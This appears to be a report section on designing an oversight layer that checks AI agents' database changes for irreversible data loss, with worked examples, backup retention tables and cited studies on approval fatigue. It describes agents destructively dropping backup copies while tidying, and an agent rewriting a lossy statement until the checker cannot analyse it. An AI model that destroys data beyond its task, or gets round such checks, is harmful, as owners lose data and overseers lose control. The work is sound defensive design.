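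In PostgreSQL, a team can avoid both problems by making the round trip part of the real run. One transaction locks the tables, saves a temporary copy, applies the migration, applies the inverse to a copy of the migrated data and compares the result with the saved copy. It commits only if they match. Nobody else can write to the tables until the transaction finishes, which may be acceptable for a small shop at night but not for a busy one at noon. MySQL can't do this for most schema changes, because it commits them immediately.

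A trial run doesn't show what code will do when it runs again on other data. For example, the earlier statement clears out old notes once there are more than 1,000 orders. If it ran as a nightly job, it would pass every trial until the shop received its 1,001st order. The team has to repeat the trial before each run of such code or prove that the rule is lossless.

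## How would an oversight layer combine the checks?

An oversight layer could run fast exact tests first, try any changes they don't clear on a copy of the data, and refer only the remaining cases to a person. The design below combines parts that already exist in research systems and migration tools, but the combination is untested.

With each change, the layer receives a scope, which lists the rows and columns that the task should alter and any information that it should destroy. The agent shouldn't write the scope alone, because an agent that has misunderstood the task would write one that matches its mistake. A separate model could draft it from the user's request, without seeing the agent's SQL, and ask the user about anything unclear. The layer then works through these steps:

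1. Parse the change into statements. If the change is a Python script, run it on a branch of the database and record the SQL it sends.
2. Find every column that the statements write to, including columns that triggers and cascading deletes affect. If the change only adds new tables or columns, allow it.
3. Read the constraints from the database itself and ignore any that existing rows might break. PostgreSQL, for example, can add a constraint marked `NOT VALID`, which it enforces for new rows without checking the old ones.
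4. Run the sound checker described earlier, which uses a solver, the chase and a search of small databases. The verdict is lossless, lossy or undetermined.
5. Unless the verdict is lossless, run the change and its proposed inverse on a copy of today's data, and compare the result with the original.
6. Decide what to do:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The change is lossless, or loses only what the scope says it should destroy | allow it |
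| An inverse that contains no data restores today's data exactly | allow this one run and keep the inverse |
| The change may lose other information, but alters only values within the scope | ask the agent to store a complement, then allow it |
| The change may lose information outside the scope, or nobody may keep a complement | stop it and show a person the witness pair |

If the layer has no witness pair for an undetermined change, it can show the person the rows that changed on the copy. An approval should cover only the exact SQL and schema version that the layer tested.

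### Two of the shop's changes

Suppose the shop asks an agent to reduce its plan codes to A and B, so the scope is the plan column for every customer. The agent submits `UPDATE customers SET plan = left(plan, 1)`. The solver finds that A1 and A2 both become A, so the change is lossy. The round-trip check also fails.

All the changed values are within the scope, so the layer sends the collision back to the agent and asks for a complement. The agent adds a statement that first saves the digits in a table that the agent's account can't alter afterwards. Both tests now pass, and the layer allows the change without interrupting anyone.

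Now suppose the shop asks an agent to mark order 102 as shipped. Even the correct UPDATE loses information, because nobody can tell from the result whether the order was previously paid or packed. The scope lists the old status of order 102 as something the task should destroy, so the layer would allow that statement. But the agent forgets the WHERE clause, and the layer finds a witness pair outside the scope. Its two instances differ only in order 101:

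| | Order 101 before | Order 101 after |
|---|---|---|
| instance I | paid | shipped |
| instance J | cancelled | shipped |

A complement would preserve the old statuses, but it wouldn't correct the new ones. The shop's software would treat order 101 as already sent, so the customer who paid for it would never get her lamp. The layer therefore stops the UPDATE and shows a person the pair and the other orders the statement would change.

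The exact tests would pass a wrong change that loses nothing, such as raising every price by 10% when the shop wanted to raise only one. To catch that mistake, the layer would also have to check the rows that changed on the copy against the scope.

### Losses that take several steps

Suppose the shop also has a table of products, and an agent makes every price end in .99. It first copies the prices to a new column in case something goes wrong. A month later, another agent finds the extra column, sees that no application uses it, and drops it:

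| Step | Lamp's price | Lamp's price_old | Can the shop recover the original price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.20 | | yes |
| 1. Copy price to price_old | 41.20 | 41.20 | yes |
| 2. Overwrite price | 41.99 | 41.20 | yes |
| 3. Drop price_old | 41.99 | | no |

The first two steps together are lossless, but adding the third makes the sequence lossy, because a lamp that cost 41.50 would also have ended up at 41.99.

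A checker that judged each step separately would raise a false alarm at the second step. The schema has no rule that price_old must equal price, so the checker would have to allow for databases in which the two columns differ and overwriting price would lose information. The third step, where the loss happens, looks like tidying. The column's name makes it look like a leftover, and no query in a protected list taken from the application's code would use it. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents told to tidy up dropped the backup copy of the orders table in much the same way.

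The layer should therefore compare the database after each step with the database at the start of the sequence. For three steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, it tests T₁, then T₁ followed by T₂, and then all three. A sequence of lossless steps is always lossless. Once a sequence has lost something, no later step can restore it without outside data, so the layer can identify the step at which the loss became final, which here is T₃.

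Testing the whole sequence also prevents some false alarms. An agent might rename a column by adding a new one, copying the values and dropping the original. A test of the drop alone would flag a loss, even though the three statements together lose no information.

When the steps are weeks apart, the layer needs a lasting record. After the prices are overwritten, it would record that price_old holds the only copy of the original prices. The layer would then treat any later statement that alters or drops that column as losing the original prices, whichever agent sent it. The record would have to follow the column if someone renamed it, and stay in force until a person accepted the loss.

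### How much does a clean result prove?

If the layer finds no loss, the evidence may be a proof, a successful trial or merely a search that found nothing. Recording all three as a pass would hide which kind of evidence supports the result.

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to move code from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, then runs the translated code in a test database. If the code can't run because a table or function it needs is missing, the tool reports a lower verification level instead of a pass. It keeps this level separate from the outcome, so reviewers can distinguish accepted code that never fully ran from accepted code that did.

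*A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generated PostgreSQL scripts for 623 of 1,006 files. Only 380 of the scripts ran, so the success rate falls from 62% to 38% if we count only those. The paper proposes a series of states from "generated" to "accepted", each of which requires more evidence than the last. Later tasks would normally build only on code that had reached the state the team's policy requires.

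An oversight layer could use levels like these:

| Level | Evidence that nothing is lost | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| proved | a solver or the chase, using enforced constraints | every permitted database |
| restored | a round trip on all of today's data | one run on that data |
| searched | no witness pair among small databases | only the databases it tried |
| unchecked | none | nothing |

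The shop could then require at least "restored" for customers' balances and accept "searched" for a log of page views. A nightly job would need "proved".

### How many alerts would people get?

Nobody has measured how often agents' changes are lossy or how often a good checker would return "undetermined", so the following rates are hypothetical. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes a week, 5% are lossy in ways that the scope doesn't cover, and five changes would lose something the shop needs. Suppose also that complements and round trips settle 80% of the lossy and undetermined cases without a person, but none of those five. The weekly load then depends mostly on the rate of undetermined verdicts:

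| Undetermined verdicts | Alerts if a person sees every case | Alerts after complements and round trips | Alerts that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 14 | 5 |
| 10% | 150 | 30 | 5 |
| 30% | 350 | 70 | 5 |

With 10% undetermined, the automatic steps raise the share of alerts that matter from one in 30 to one in six. That could make a large difference, because people handle frequent warnings badly.

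Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The layer flags all five of the shop's harmful changes each week, but if the shop's reviewers did no better than the testers, they would stop fewer than one a week at the higher rate and about one a month at the lower rate.

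The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the owner of a live database. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing permission prompts with an automatic check. But its figures from ordinary use are consistent with those results. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point turned prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

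Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that people read more carefully when the question calls for a decision, though it doesn't show that they catch more errors, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another. A warning like "Order 101 could have been paid or cancelled, and you won't be able to tell" may get more attention than a line of SQL, but someone would have to test that.

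Too many alerts can also lead a team to abandon a check. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, warns that engineers give up on data validation that is so strict it fails on appropriate changes. It recommends checking only rules whose violation would be devastating for users. The shop could therefore start by running the layer on balances, orders and consent records, and add other tables once the number of alerts is manageable.

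The agent can deal with many alerts itself, as it did with the plan codes. Similarly, when Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. An oversight layer would need such a limit too, or an agent could keep rewriting a lossy statement until one version was too complicated for the checker to analyse.

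### Could a language model judge reversibility instead?

Asking a model whether a change is reversible would be far simpler than building this layer. The model behind Claude Code's automatic check already does something similar. In the experiment above, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which is much better than the testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, while a statement that merges plan codes looks routine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

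Models have had less success judging whether a write can be undone. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained two small models to help after an agent has strayed from its task. The model reviews the agent's steps for any that were off-task, lists the writes the agent made in them, and uses the affected services' documentation to sort those writes into reversible and irreversible. A larger model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Training raised the better small model's score from 0.66 to 0.95 for recognising off-task steps, but only from 0.72 to 0.78 for judging reversibility.

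Another model assigned these scores, using 20 test prompts for each kind of question. The paper warns that the larger model may miss answers that rely on nonexistent undo commands. The system never runs the undo commands and escalates every off-task write it finds to a person, so the experiment didn't test whether the "reversible" writes could be reversed. The tested models have about two billion parameters or fewer, and a leading model would probably do much better.

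Even a perfect judge would need more than the statement, such as the current types of the columns. Whether a write is reversible can also change later. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write irreversible if nothing available at recovery time can restore the earlier state from the information the agent has then. By this definition, overwriting the prices is reversible until someone drops price_old.

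A model would be more useful for suggesting cases a program can check. A search of small databases might never try a first name with a space in it, but a model that saw the two name columns could suggest "Mary Ann" immediately. The layer would run the migration on the suggested pair and see whether the results were the same. A bad suggestion would waste a little computing time but couldn't produce a false verdict.

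The model could also raise its own concerns, provided that it can't overrule the other checks. Grynets and colleagues use this arrangement in an email system. A model drafts a reply and proposes an action, and fixed code decides whether to allow it. If the model asks for human review, the code can become stricter but never more lenient. The researchers tested the code by enumerating the types of action, the departments and both settings of the review flag, and confirmed that it never approved an action with an external recipient. An oversight layer could be tested similarly, by checking that no answer from the model can make the layer allow a change marked "lossy".

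### Why not rely on backups?

In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the vendors' minimum backups reversed every scripted loss of protected rows. But someone has to notice a silent loss before the last good backup expires, which may be in only a few days, so a shop that can restore yesterday's database may still need these checks.

Defaults can depend on who creates the database. According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, a database created in Amazon's web console keeps automatic backups for seven days by default, but one created from the command line or through the API keeps them for only one. Agents typically use the command line. Neon's *History window*, Supabase's *Database Backups*, Prisma's *Backups*, Replit's *Data recovery* and Microsoft's documentation for Azure SQL Database give similar periods:

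| Service | Standard retention | Longest standard retention |
|---|---|---|
| Neon, free plan | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Neon, paid plans | 1 day | 7 or 30 days |
| AWS (Amazon RDS) | 1 or 7 days | 35 days |
| Microsoft (Azure SQL Database) | 7 days | 35 days |
| Supabase, daily backups | 7 or 14 days | 30 days |
| Prisma Postgres | 7 days | 30 days |
| Replit, production databases | 7 days | 28 days |

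Azure can also keep backups for up to ten years, but this is off by default.

Silent losses can easily take longer than this to discover. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved low-level corruption or deletion that came to light weeks or months after the faulty software was released. It also reports that most account hijackings and data integrity problems come to light within 60 days, which is longer than any standard period in the table. Google has unusually good detection, with daily checks that find inconsistencies in Gmail's data within 24 hours, so a small shop without such checks would probably take longer.

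Keeping backups for longer costs money. Supabase charges $100 a month for the ability to restore a database to any moment in the past seven days, and $400 for 28 days. Old backups, like complements, also conflict with requests to erase data.

Restoring a backup can also destroy data. If the shop discovers after three weeks that it needs the old plan codes, restoring the whole database in place would erase three weeks of orders. Supabase and Prisma warn about losing recent data this way. The safer method is to restore the backup as a separate database and copy back only the missing values. Azure always restores to a new database, and Supabase and Prisma offer this as an option.

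Copying back works well for plan codes, because the customer's id links each old code to the right row. A customer who has since moved from B to A needs a separate decision, as she would with a complement. The merged duplicate accounts are harder to restore, because Mary Ann Lee may have placed new orders and spent part of the combined balance, and the backup can't show which account those transactions belong to. Google notes that merging old data with current data makes a restore much more complicated, and that later changes to the schema can make old backups ineffective. Restoring a database on Replit doesn't change the application's code, so new code may have to read tables in an old layout.

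Backups are enough when someone will notice the loss in time and can repair it without discarding newer data. Someone will usually notice in time if a dropped table takes the website down, and restoring it quickly avoids discarding newer data. Backups are also enough for a wrong value in a record that nobody edits after creation, such as an old invoice, if a regular check will find the error before the backup expires. If the shop compares its balances with its bank records once a month, an error can go unnoticed for up to 31 days. Backups kept for 35 days then leave at least four days to find the cause and copy the old values back, while backups kept for seven days will often have expired. The agent must also have no access to the backups. A test database that anyone can rebuild from a script doesn't need backups.
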